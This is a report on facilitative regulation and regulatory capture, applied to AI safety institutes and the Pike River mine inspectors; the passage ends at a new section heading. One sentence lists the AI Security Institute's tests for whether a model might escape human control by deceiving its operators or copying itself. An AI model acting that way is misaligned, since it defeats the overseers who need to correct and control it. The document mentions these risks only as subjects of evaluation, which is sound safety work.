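# Risks when AI safety regulators act as facilitators for the firms they oversee

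## What a facilitative regulator is, and who oversees AI

A facilitative regulator sees its main job as helping firms to proceed, through advice, negotiation and quick service. Many bodies that oversee dangerous work, such as mining, aviation or chemical storage, take this approach at least some of the time, often for good reasons. A firm that trusts an inspector tells the inspector more, and most managers would rather fix a fault than fight about it. But a regulator that relies on a firm's goodwill can lose it by reporting bad news, so it is unclear whether such a regulator can still find out, and report, that the firm is dangerous.

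The question now arises for artificial intelligence because several governments have set up institutes that test the most advanced AI models by agreement with the companies that build them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, but did not release it to the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks around the world. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only government organisation outside the United States given access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who created the institute, told the reporters that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". AISI was able to test Mythos, however, because Anthropic gave it access.

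### Regulators, evaluators and standards bodies

People call many kinds of bodies "regulators", so it is more useful to sort them by what they can do to a firm against its will. The four most important powers are demanding information, publishing findings, stopping an activity, and punishing the firm.

A regulator, in the strict sense, has legal power to demand information and to stop or punish firms that break the rules. An evaluator examines a product and reports on it, but has no legal power over its maker. A standards body sets out good practice in standards that are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a large buyer requires them.

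| Body | Demand information | Publish | Stop an activity | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Yes, by law | Usually | Yes | Yes, itself or through the courts |
| Evaluator | No; it works with what the firm supplies or what anyone can buy | Yes, unless an agreement or its own government prevents it | No | No |
| Standards body | No | Standards, rather than findings about a firm | No | No |

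One agency can do several of these jobs. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, shares the results with the public and sets national safety standards, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). An evaluator without the other powers can still have a good deal of influence by publishing its results, since a bad one may reduce a firm's sales or alarm a minister. But it has almost no other means of influence, and if it cannot publish, it can only pass its findings to someone with more power, who may not act on them.

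### One inspector and one fault

Arguments about soft regulation tend to conflate four things: advice, cooperative enforcement, client-service culture and regulatory capture. A hypothetical case helps to separate them. An inspector visits a warehouse full of drums of solvent, whose vapour can explode. The vapour alarm is still off after someone disabled it because it kept sounding for no reason.

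Suppose she gives advice. She explains that the alarm must run whenever there are drums in the building, and she mentions a sensor that gives other warehouses fewer false alarms. Advice carries no deadline or threat, and after giving it she can still do everything the law allows.

Under cooperative enforcement, she and the manager agree that the alarm will work by Friday. She writes down the date and comes back that day. If the alarm is still off, she orders the firm to empty the building. She would much rather not issue that order, but the agreement works in large part because the manager believes she would issue it.

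Now suppose she works in an office with a client-service culture, where habits and performance measures treat the overseen firm as a customer whose satisfaction counts as success. Her office surveys firms after each visit and tracks how quickly she closes cases. She accepts the manager's promise and closes the case. On Friday the manager calls to ask whether the alarm can wait because a big shipment is due. She moves the date, and a month later she moves it again. She has done well by her office's measures, and nobody has bribed or pressured her.

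Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own actions, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The warehouse owners' trade association might persuade the ministry to rewrite its guidance so that a night watchman counts as an alarm. Or the firm might tell her superior about a well-paid job, after which the superior tells her to drop the matter.

On the day of the visit, advice, cooperative enforcement and client service look much the same to an onlooker, who sees a polite conversation and a promise. The difference shows on Friday, when the promise is due. An onlooker who learns only that the alarm is still off a month later cannot tell client service from capture, and the two need different remedies. Better performance measures might fix a client-service culture, but they would do little about capture through a job offer.

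So friendliness is a poor test of whether a regulator is facilitative. A regulator can give plenty of advice and prefer agreements while still overseeing firms strictly, provided it follows up and is willing to act.

### Why a regulated firm is not a customer

Client-service language entered regulation because governments wanted less red tape and politer officials, and the private sector had a ready-made vocabulary for that. In *Regulated Experience (Rx)*, Warner and Pink (2025) argue that the vocabulary also brought in the wrong relationship between regulators and firms. Rob Warner is a strategist at New Zealand's maritime regulator, and Grant Pink is a consultant on regulatory practice. Their editorial earlier that year (Pink and Warner, 2025) defined "regulated experience" as what a firm goes through when it is subject to rules, checks and legal duties, as distinct from what a person goes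 through as a customer or client.

Regulated firms differ from customers mainly in how much choice they have. A shop's customers can go elsewhere, so the shop sensibly treats satisfaction as success and loses revenue when it fails. A regulated firm cannot opt out without giving up the activity. The regulator succeeds when it meets the aims that the law sets, whatever the firm would prefer, and when it fails, other people get hurt. Wauchop and Manch (2017), in *Are regulated parties customers?*, point out that regulated parties buy nothing and often have little choice in the matter. Pink and Warner quote an older line from the scholar Malcolm Sparrow that regulators "deliver obligations, rather than services". At the solvent warehouse, the closest thing to a customer for the inspector's work is the worker on the night shift, whom the inspector's office does not survey.

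Warner and Pink do not want hostile inspectors. They describe a building inspector whose job includes both help and enforcement. On Monday morning the inspector patiently helps a small business owner find a cheap way to meet earthquake rules. That afternoon the inspector issues formal notices to a developer who keeps ignoring safety standards, and on Friday gives evidence in court that will probably bankrupt a builder who knowingly used substandard materials. An agency that scores its staff on satisfaction will find the Monday morning work easy and the Friday work very hard. Warner and Pink would still measure whether firms can find the forms and understand the rules, but they would call this accessibility and never treat it as the main sign of success.

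Warner and Pink's clearest evidence that the wording matters is the environmental regulator of the Australian state of Victoria, which adopted "client focused" language in 2006. They cite a 2011 review by Krpan, who concluded that the new language had diminished the agency's enforcement role. They describe a similar shift away from enforcement at New Zealand's transport agency and Australia's financial regulator. Reviewers examined all of these agencies after something had gone wrong. The cases don't include agencies that called firms "clients" for twenty years without a scandal, so they show how the shift can happen but not how often. Some of these agencies may also have adopted the language because they had already become less willing to enforce the rules. Warner and Pink concede that their approach has had little empirical validation so far.

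### Rare disasters and clean records

A regulator that enforces restaurant hygiene rules too leniently will find out fairly soon, because people fall ill. Where accidents are catastrophic but rare, a regulator may be too lenient for a long time before an accident reveals it.

The solvent warehouse has two kinds of accident. Crushed fingers and bad backs happen every month, so anyone who counts them will notice within a year or so if their number doubles. An explosion may happen once in the life of the building, or never. Suppose a well-run warehouse has a 1% chance of an explosion in any year and a badly run one has a 5% chance. The probability of ten years without an explosion is 0.99^10, or about 90%, for the well-run warehouse and 0.95^10, or about 60%, for the badly run one, so either will probably go a decade without one. An observer who started with even odds on which kind of warehouse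 this was should be only about 60% confident after ten quiet years that it is well run. Showing from a clean record alone that the yearly risk is below 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence, would take about 300 years.

A regulator can use accident counts to judge how well sites are run when it oversees many similar ones. An inspectorate with a thousand solvent warehouses would expect about 10 explosions a year if all were well run and 50 if all were badly run, so it could soon tell the difference. This doesn't work when the sites are few or differ from one another, as with underground coal mines in a small country or a handful of AI developers who keep replacing their models.

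The count of ordinary injuries doesn't fill the gap either, because the causes are different. Gloves and handrails prevent crushed fingers and falls but do nothing about vapour. I think Warner and Pink make a mistake here, however one reads the arithmetic.

They cite a fall in New Zealand's serious injury rate, from 16.2 to 11.8 per 100,000 workers between 2015 and 2023, as a sign that workplace regulation improved after the Pike River coal mine disaster, which killed 29 men in 2010. The fall may show that common hazards such as ladders and forklifts now injure fewer workers, but it is very weak evidence about the chance of another disaster like Pike River.

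A lax regulator can therefore look successful for years, until a building explodes. Firms are content, cases close quickly, and injuries may even be falling, while a stricter agency with the same record looks as if it harasses firms for nothing. To judge the danger earlier, someone has to check warning signs such as gas readings, near misses and broken alarms, and then confront the firm over a fault that has not yet hurt anyone. Stopping work is certain to cost the firm money immediately, but nobody sees the accident it prevents. An inspector who needs the firm's goodwill will find it hardest to risk losing it when no one has been hurt.

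### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to stop a release. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They mainly evaluate models, using tasks and attacks to learn what a model can do and how it behaves. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four things to test: whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or acquire weapons, what harm it might do to society through persuasion or bias, whether its safeguards hold against a determined attacker, and whether it might escape human control,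 for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself. The UK body became the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its US counterpart, in the Commerce Department, has had three names and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It focuses on what NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

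These institutes need the companies' consent for a practical reason as well as a legal one. A car tester can buy a car from a dealer, but an unreleased model exists only on computers that the developer controls, so pre-deployment testing (tests by an outside body before release) requires the developer to give access. In the UK, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give access under voluntary agreements, as Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026, and NIST also describes the American partnerships as voluntary. The British government chose this design openly, writing in 2023 that the institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. Araujo and colleagues argue that a small technical body without hard powers can move fast and stay out of political fights, though they also report a worry that closeness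 to industry might affect its impartiality. The main exception is the EU AI Office, which does much of the same technical work but also enforces a law.

"AI safety regulator" is therefore a loose term for most of these bodies. By their powers, AISI and CAISSI are evaluators that also do some work on standards. The inspector in the warehouse could offer cooperation because she had an order to fall back on, which an institute's staff do not. The developer can also leave the arrangement, which a regulated firm cannot. An AI company therefore does resemble a customer in the respect that matters most to Warner and Pink's argument.

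Helping AI companies is also part of these bodies' official role. NIST presents CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for its work on safeguards: to inform governments about AI's risks and to help leading developers strengthen their systems. This help is legitimate, since nobody can exploit a weakness that a company fixes before release. It is unclear what happens when a company does not want to fix one.

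The institutes have some leverage. Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies may cooperate partly because they expect tougher enforcement if they refuse, and the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, thinks regulation is needed now. In July 2026, it called for a dedicated regulator with powers to compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when harm appears, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

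In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister, Narayan (2026), compared the present moment to 1833, when Britain appointed four factory inspectors for thousands of mills because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. AISI is far better staffed, with over a hundred technical experts. But the four inspectors had a law they could enforce without the mill owners' agreement.

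## Regulatory capture: what the theory says and what counts as proof

Since at least the 1950s, scholars have studied how industries come to control their regulators, and they disagree about the mechanism. The mechanism matters in practice because bribes, elections and friendships leave different evidence and call for different remedies.

### Old agencies and organised industries

The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) that regulatory agencies have a life cycle. Public anger about some abuse builds until the legislature creates an agency. The young agency is keen but inexperienced, and it faces firms with better lawyers and more at stake. By the time it matures, the public and the politicians have lost interest, and only the firms are still in regular contact with it. Its staff learn to avoid conflict with them. In old age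 the agency mostly protects the industry's existing arrangements.

One of Bernstein's main pieces of evidence was an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older the commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that this was only a prediction by someone with a stake in the outcome, and does not show that the commission did what Olney expected. The life cycle also describes a pattern more than a mechanism, and does not explain why some old agencies stay strict or why others are weak from the start.

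The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry often wants regulation and obtains it from politicians in return for votes and money, so the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His examples included occupational licences and state weight limits for trucks.

The public tends to lose because the harm is spread across many people while the gains go to a few. Suppose ten solvent warehouses sell to 200,000 customers, and a licensing rule that keeps out new competitors would raise prices by $5 a year for each customer. The customers would lose $1,000,000. The owners would gain only $80,000 each, or $800,000 together, because higher prices also drive away some sales, so the rule would cause a net loss of $200,000. Yet it would make sense for each owner to spend up to $80,000 a year to get the rule, while an hour spent writing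 to the ministry is worth more to a customer than the $5 at stake. A campaign against the rule would save customers as a group much more than it cost, but each of them does better by letting the others pay for it.

The same incentives work against safety rules. Suppose a rule on vapour alarms would cost each owner $80,000 a year and give each of 200,000 neighbours extra safety worth $5. The rule is worth having, but the owners have as much reason to fight it as they had to seek the licence, and the neighbours have just as little reason to defend it. Stigler was mainly concerned with industries that use rules to block competitors. Carpenter and Moss call the weakening of protective rules "corrosive capture", and they think the plausible cases of recent decades look more like this than like the cases that concerned Stigler.

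### Votes, secrets and clients

If Stigler were entirely right, industries would get everything they wanted, and they plainly don't. Sam Peltzman, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), explained why a self-interested regulator might stop halfway. Peltzman's regulator wants political support and can draw it from both sides. Write M for support, p for the price that the regulator allows and π for the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises and grows as profit rises, so the regulator settles on the price at which

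−∂M/∂p = (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp)

The left side is the support the regulator loses among customers when the price rises slightly, and the right side is the support it gains from the industry. Near the profit-maximising price, a further rise adds almost nothing to profit (dπ/dp is close to zero) but still angers customers. The regulator therefore sets the price below the one the industry would prefer.

A ministry deciding how many alarm tests to require faces a similar choice. Suppose it requires four a year and considers dropping them one at a time. Each cut gains it 30, 20, 10 and 5 units of support from the owners, and loses it 5, 10, 20 and 40 units from the neighbours. It drops two tests, because the third cut would lose more support than it gained. If a warehouse then explodes and the neighbours come to care three times as much, the losses become 15, 30, 60 and 120, and the ministry would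 drop only one. Even if nobody bribes it, a regulator like this gets stricter after every disaster and relaxes as memories fade.

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole focus on what the regulator knows. In their model, an agency oversees a firm for a legislature. The firm knows its own costs, the legislature does not, and the agency sometimes finds out. The agency can hide its evidence but cannot forge any. Suppose the firm can do a job for $6 million, but the legislature thinks the cost may be $10 million and pays that. If the agency reported the true cost, the firm would lose $4 million, so it would spend up to that much on favours to keep the agency quiet.

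Favours, however, are an inefficient way to pay officials. If a dollar that the firm spends on, say, a future job is worth only 25 cents to the official, then $4 million of favours is worth $1 million, and the legislature can keep the official honest with a reward slightly above that. Laffont and Tirole found that the threat of such deals also pushes the legislature towards contracts that leave the firm less to gain from hiding its costs, even though these contracts give it less reason to cut them. The same reasoning applies to safety when the firm hides a danger instead of its costs. The official's silence about the alarm is worth whatever a closure order would cost the warehouse. Of the economic models, this one comes closest to the position of an institute that tests unreleased AI models, since its staff may learn things about a product that neither the public nor the legislature knows.

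James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies by who gains and who pays. In "client politics", a small group (the client) gains and everyone else pays a little, as with the warehouse licence. With a safety rule, a few firms pay and everyone else gains a little. Wilson called this "entrepreneurial politics", because such a rule usually needs a campaigner to rouse the public, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. This supplies part of what Bernstein's life cycle lacked. After the law passes, the campaigner moves on and the new agency is left dealing mainly with the firms.

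### Capture without a bribe

In all of these economic models, the regulator favors the firm in return for something. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asked why American bank regulators so often sided with the banks before the crash of 2007–2009, when many of them seem to have sincerely believed they were serving the public. Kwak argued that regulators, like other people, more readily accept a view from someone who belongs to their own group, someone they look up to, or someone they know. Kwak calls the result cultural capture.

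An incident from 2010 illustrates group identity. Staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a big financial institution, where an executive mistook an employee of the bank regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

To show the effect of status, Kwak cites an experiment in which researchers labelled some players "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores but in effect at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Bankers had wealth and glamour, and by the 1990s some winners of the Nobel Prize in economics also supported financial innovation. That status could sway an official who had to decide whom to believe about a new risk model but could not follow its mathematics.

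A study of relationships at work found that a supermarket cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues behind her, who could see her work, but only if they often shared shifts. Financial regulators also met some people much more often than others. In 2011, the chair of the US derivatives regulator said that probably more than 90% of 475 recent meetings had been with large institutions or corporations.

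This account fits facilitation better than the bribery models do. The warehouse inspector sees a reasonable manager with a shipment to get out, and she believes that staying on good terms will make the warehouse safer. She does not think she is selling anything, so rules about gifts and future jobs would not change her behaviour. Kwak quotes Adair Turner, then chair of the UK's Financial Services Authority, on regulators' tendency to engage in "problem solving" with a bank when they should have enforced the rules, which is close to a definition of facilitation. Kwak also expects these influences to matter most where a subject is complex and the agency has few people to study it.

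Friendly language can hide a financial motive, though. The US regulator of savings banks, which Kwak considers one of the worst offenders, seems to have courted fee-paying "customers" by promising lax oversight. An agency that depends on such fees has an ordinary financial motive to be lenient, whatever its staff feel about bankers.

Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. The experiments mostly involved people playing games for small sums, so statistical studies of real overseers are a better test. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, a blog post about the work, Kwak (2013) wrote that the hard part was telling cultural capture from a rival explanation, "plain old ideology". Some officials would have believed in free markets even if they had never met a banker. The effect of contact with industry also varies between agencies.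 Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, where people probably go to work because they already have strong views about protecting the environment.

### What an accuser has to show

Carpenter and Moss define capture so that it covers all of these mechanisms. Regulation must be "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interest, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". From this they derive a test. Someone who alleges capture should:

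- state what the public interest is, in a form that evidence or argument could defeat;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry meant this to happen, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

A motive is not enough, since nearly every firm has one. Nor is it enough that the industry came out ahead.

The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests reading it from the legislature's statutes. This works well when a statute is clear. In one of Kwak's examples, the Federal Reserve declined to examine mortgage lenders that were not banks, although a 1994 law applied to certain mortgages regardless of who made them. The method works less well for another of Kwak's cases. While a customer was suing Citibank over late fees, the national bank regulator proposed a rule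 that classed such fees as interest, which freed the bank from California's limits on them. This looks like a rescue to a critic, but one can also argue that a single set of rules makes credit cheaper. A critic who alleges capture would have to answer that argument as well as point to the bank's victory.

Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose honest regulation of solvent warehouses would bring net benefits of $10 million a year. If the owners' influence cuts this to $4 million, capture is weak, and the public is still better off than with no regulation. If the figure falls to minus $2 million, capture is strong, and the public would do better to abolish the regulation or start again with a new agency. Later in the same book, Moss and Carpenter write that most, perhaps all, regulatory systems are weakly captured, but they suspect strong capture is far less common.

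Even a safety regulator that is merely feeble can be worse than no regulator, because its checks can create false assurance, which is confidence they do not justify. If parents let their children play beside the warehouse because an inspector visits it, a useless inspection leaves them worse off than no inspection would.

### The test at three warehouses

Suppose the law on solvent warehouses exists to prevent explosions. The owners' association has trials showing that monthly alarm checks catch dangerous faults that yearly checks miss. It hides the trials, tells the ministry that yearly checks are just as good, and gets the rule changed. Leaked emails reveal the plan, and the ministry's published reasons repeat the association's claims. This is capture because the statute defines the public interest, the trials show that the new rule harms it, and the emails and the ministry's reasons connect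 the change to the industry.

In another country the largest owner campaigns for a rule that requires an expensive new alarm, partly in the hope that smaller rivals will close. Several do, but explosions also fall by enough to justify the cost. The owner wanted to hurt rivals and got richer, but the charge of capture fails because policy moved towards the public interest. Carpenter and Moss criticise the economist W. Kip Viscusi for skipping this check on the public interest in his work on American cotton dust rules. Large textile firms that had already complied stopped asking for changes, and Viscusi inferred that they valued the rules as a barrier to newcomers. Inertia or broad public support could also explain why they stopped.

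The last case is facilitation without capture. A new director wants the inspectorate to be known for good service, so she introduces satisfaction surveys and a ten-day target for closing cases. No firm asked for either, and broken alarms begin to stay off for months. Policy has moved away from the public interest and the owners are saving money, but they did not cause the change. Managers ask for later deadlines, as they always have, but inspectors now agree because of the target. A journalist would find no secret meetings, yet the neighbours are in as much danger as if there had been some. If the owners later noticed the benefit and successfully lobbied to keep the target, the case would become capture from then on.

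Carpenter and Moss count cultural capture as regulatory capture only if firms set out to shape how regulators think, for their own benefit and at the public's expense. Kwak accepts that some of what he describes would not meet this test. Similarly, the mine inspectors' failure to stop a dangerous mine at Pike River does not by itself show that the company steered them.

### Has industry captured AI policy?

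The most direct study of this question is by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, two with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with European and British policy experts. They contacted nobody who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. These are the channels of influence for which they give clear counts:

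| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials in meetings and at social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research through funding and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts, or release only the flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for expertise and success | 7 |
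| Media capture | Sponsor coverage and cultivate journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Most feared weak regulation or none, which is corrosive capture, and only three discussed companies that might use rules against competitors. Nobody suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as Kwak's officials did with banks, but the US institute was only a few months old at the time, so there were hardly any AI regulators who could have done so.

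The interviewers showed experts a list of channels and asked which were most relevant, so the counts show which channels these experts thought important, not how often companies used them or whether they changed a policy. The sample was not random, and outsiders can only guess at much of what happens in private meetings.

Interviews with insiders cannot settle whether regulators have been captured. For CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative?* (2016), consultants interviewed 73 people in finance, 51 from firms and 22 from regulators. Most did not see capture as a persistent or harmful feature of regulation, and only one believed that the industry could capture its regulators. They may have been right, but people who share a culture are poorly placed to notice its influence on them, and many of those interviewed had an interest in the answer.

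Newer work has moved from interviews to documents. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Few of these instances would pass Carpenter and Moss's test without further evidence, because the mechanisms include "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", and an article could count without any sign that a policy had changed. The results also depended on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that the researchers drew from their own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 that they sampled from Reuters. Before discussion, the two readers of each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure how far capture occurs, and their list is best read as a guide to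 where to look for it.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested the narrower idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. They studied 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for public comments alone as a means of capture. This agrees with the interviews, in which nine experts mentioned information management and only one mentioned information overload. However, public comments don't reveal whether a company is withholding its test results. Withholding results is the channel most relevant to an institute that depends on developers for access, and neither study can show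 how well it works.

### Is "capture" just an insult?

Critics of the concept say that people allege capture whenever they dislike a decision. The Brookings book review *What is regulatory capture?* calls it a "rather undisciplined political idea", and the AI debate supports that description. Birhane and colleagues want the public to treat capture as an emergency and defend regulation against it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the danger of capture to argue against having a central AI regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) also warns that hasty AI laws may expose the public to capture, because the technology changes fast and the firms hold most of the knowledge and resources. These arguments give reasons to expect capture but don't show that it has happened.

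Stigler is partly to blame for the idea that finding who gained from a rule proves capture. He wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects" of a policy. But almost every rule makes somebody richer, so a search for winners will nearly always succeed, as the economist Roger Noll warned. By that test, almost every regulator would count as captured.

A stated test answers this objection because an accuser can fail it. The charge against the association that hid its trials would fail if better trials showed that yearly checks work just as well, or if the ministry had made its decision before the association called. But some real cases of capture will fail the test too. Carpenter and Moss think the best-supported American case is the former Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines out of the market, and even there they find the industry's role hard to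 prove. They accept that their standard may miss some capture because they think false accusations are currently far more common.

Requiring proof of intent is sensible for scholars, but a safety minister who waited for it would often wait too long, because it is usually in a firm's own files. Evidence that alarms stay off for months is reason enough for the minister to scrap the ten-day target, whoever is to blame. Proof of intent is needed to punish a firm for what its regulator did.

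## Pike River: how the mine inspectors dealt with the company

At the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, government inspectors knew about several serious faults and raised them politely with the company, but never issued a formal notice. On Friday 19 November 2010, methane exploded in the mine while 31 men were inside. Twenty-nine of them died, at once or soon afterwards, from the blast or the poisonous air. One was a 17-year-old on an orientation visit who was due to start work the following Monday. Two men in the entrance tunnel, some distance from the workings, escaped.

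The best record of the inspectors' dealings with the company is the 2012 *Commission's Report* of the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy, a public inquiry to which both inspectors gave evidence. Its second volume reconstructs the disaster in the part beginning with the chapter *Friday afternoon, 19 November 2010*, and examines the inspectors' department in the part beginning with *Major change is required*.

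### The company and its gas

Coal releases methane, which explodes easily when it makes up between 5% and 15% of the air. Mines control it with ventilation, and some also drain it from the seam before digging starts. At Pike River, neither system was adequate for everything the company was trying to do.

The owner, Pike River Coal, had no other mine to earn money from and was borrowing to keep going. It had predicted more than a million tonnes of coal a year by 2008, but had shipped only 42,000 tonnes in total. It was relying on hydro mining, which cuts coal with a powerful jet of water and releases a lot of methane, and began it in September 2010 before finishing the systems it needed to produce coal safely. In the 48 days before the explosion, workers and underground supervisors reported methane at explosive levels 21 times and at lower but potentially dangerous levels 27 times, with reports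 continuing into the morning of the explosion.

New Zealand law made the employer primarily responsible for safety. The Commission found that Pike's directors and managers had exposed their workers to unacceptable risks in the drive to produce coal. They should have stopped mining until they could manage those risks. But the law also required the Department of Labour's mine inspectors to take all reasonable steps to make sure companies complied, and it gave them the power to stop dangerous work.

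### What the inspectors could do

The inspectors could enter any workplace, demand records and seize evidence. When they found a fault, department policy gave them three kinds of response. The mildest was a negotiated agreement, in which the employer agreed to an improvement without a formal notice. The second was a formal notice, either an improvement notice, which ordered the employer to correct a breach, or a prohibition notice, which stopped dangerous work until the employer dealt with the danger. The harshest was to punish the employer, with an infringement notice for a lesser offence or prosecution for a serious one.

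Under the department's procedures, inspectors were to write down each agreement with a completion date, and ordinarily to issue a notice if the employer broke it. On paper, this was cooperative enforcement, in which inspectors check that the employer has done what it agreed to do.

The inspectors at Pike River used only negotiated agreements and never set a deadline for the work. Michael Firmin, who was responsible for the mine until 2008, told the Commission that hardly any of his letters gave a deadline. He accepted that they should have, but said a company might then finish a week late, which "presents its own problems". Kevin Poynter, who took over from him, had worked in coal mining for about 30 years. The Commission considered both men adequately qualified. Both inspectors regarded Pike as a responsible company that complied with the law.

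### The fan underground, 2007

A coal mine's main fan moves fresh air through the workings. Mine operators normally put it on the surface, to one side of the opening, where an explosion is less likely to wreck it.

Firmin first inspected Pike River on 13 February 2007, when the entrance tunnel was only 320 metres long. Before they went to the mine, Peter Whittall, who later became the company's chief executive, gave a slide presentation showing that the main fan would go underground, with a back-up fan at the top of the ventilation shaft. He said the hillside above was too steep and had no space for the main fan, which would also be easier to maintain underground.

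The idea of an underground main fan worried Firmin, who had seen them in hard rock tunnels but never in a coal mine. New Zealand's regulations required employers to take all practicable steps to supply fresh air, but did not expressly forbid an underground fan. He found no ban in other countries' regulations either, and concluded that mines put their fans outside for ease of maintenance. His letter to the company two weeks later dealt with roof support and enclosed an electrical audit, but did not mention the fan. He told nobody that he was uneasy and did not consider asking an expert. He had few colleagues to ask, since he was the only mine inspector in the country from December 2006 to April 2008.

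In November 2007 Firmin learned that the fan would now go on the far side of a geological fault, where the coal lay. He asked for operational details, but they were not available. The company installed the fan in mid-2010. Poynter, by then the inspector, did not examine it or get any information about how well it worked.

The Commission easily answered the question that had puzzled Firmin. Rules in the United States, Canada, Queensland and New South Wales either require main fans to be above ground or are written on the assumption that they will be. The Commission thought Firmin should have confronted the company by November 2007 at the latest. His silence made it harder for Poynter to object, although Poynter still had about two years to do so before the fan was installed.

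The Commission listed sparks from the fan as one of five possible ignition sources for the explosion, but computer modelling suggested that the explosion was less likely to have started there than further into the mine. The fan's position did make the aftermath worse. The explosion also damaged the back-up fan on the surface, so nobody could restore the ventilation quickly.

### The ignitions, November 2008

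On 11 November 2008, methane caught fire several times in a side tunnel when a cutting machine struck hard rock. Pike's production manager, Kobus Louw, phoned Poynter two days later. By the next day they had agreed that the company would stop using the machine and blast the rock instead, with the workers out of the mine. Poynter also told the company to treat the mine as gassy. The Commission called this decisive.

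A few days later Poynter had a call from Harry Bell, a former chief inspector of coal mines who had supervised some of the early tunnelling. A senior employee of the tunnelling contractor had told Bell about ten ignitions in a fortnight. Bell blamed poor ventilation and said Poynter should prohibit work in the tunnel until the company improved it. He thought the matter so serious that he did not mind if the company learned who had reported it.

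Poynter decided that he could not intervene because no law prescribed a ventilation method for coal mines. The Commission found that he had misunderstood the regulation, which left the method to the company but required all practicable steps to supply fresh air. An inspector therefore had to judge whether the company had taken those steps. Poynter himself told Louw in an email on 19 November that the ignitions were probably caused by "insufficient ventilation at the face". He called the matter one of extreme concern and asked for the supervisors' report on each ignition, the weekly ventilation readings and a ventilation plan.

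The next day he and Firmin discussed stopping work while a ventilation engineer assessed the tunnel, but they chose to wait for a new risk assessment. The correspondence then went as follows:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 November | Louw sends a procedure for using explosives, a ventilation plan, and supervisors' reports for 24 and 25 November. Poynter replies at once that he is still waiting for the reports on the ignitions. |
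| 3 December | Louw sends two reports, both about another ignition on 15 November. |
| 24 December | Poynter writes that he has received advice of only two ignitions, while a number of people have told him there were at least ten. |
| 24 December | Louw answers that he does not know who is feeding Poynter information. He knows of ignitions on four shifts, and if there were more, the supervisors chose not to report them. |
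| 13 February 2009 | Poynter records the matter as closed. |

Poynter was persistent, though as a trainee he would have needed a colleague with a warrant to take any enforcement step. But over these three months the company had reported late, sent papers he had not asked for, and conceded that its supervisors might be hiding fires from their own managers. In a monthly report, Poynter told his superiors that he had discovered the number of ignitions only by investigating. The Commission thought the department should then have reconsidered whether Pike was a compliant company, but the department kept to negotiated agreements.

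### The second exit, 2008 to 2010

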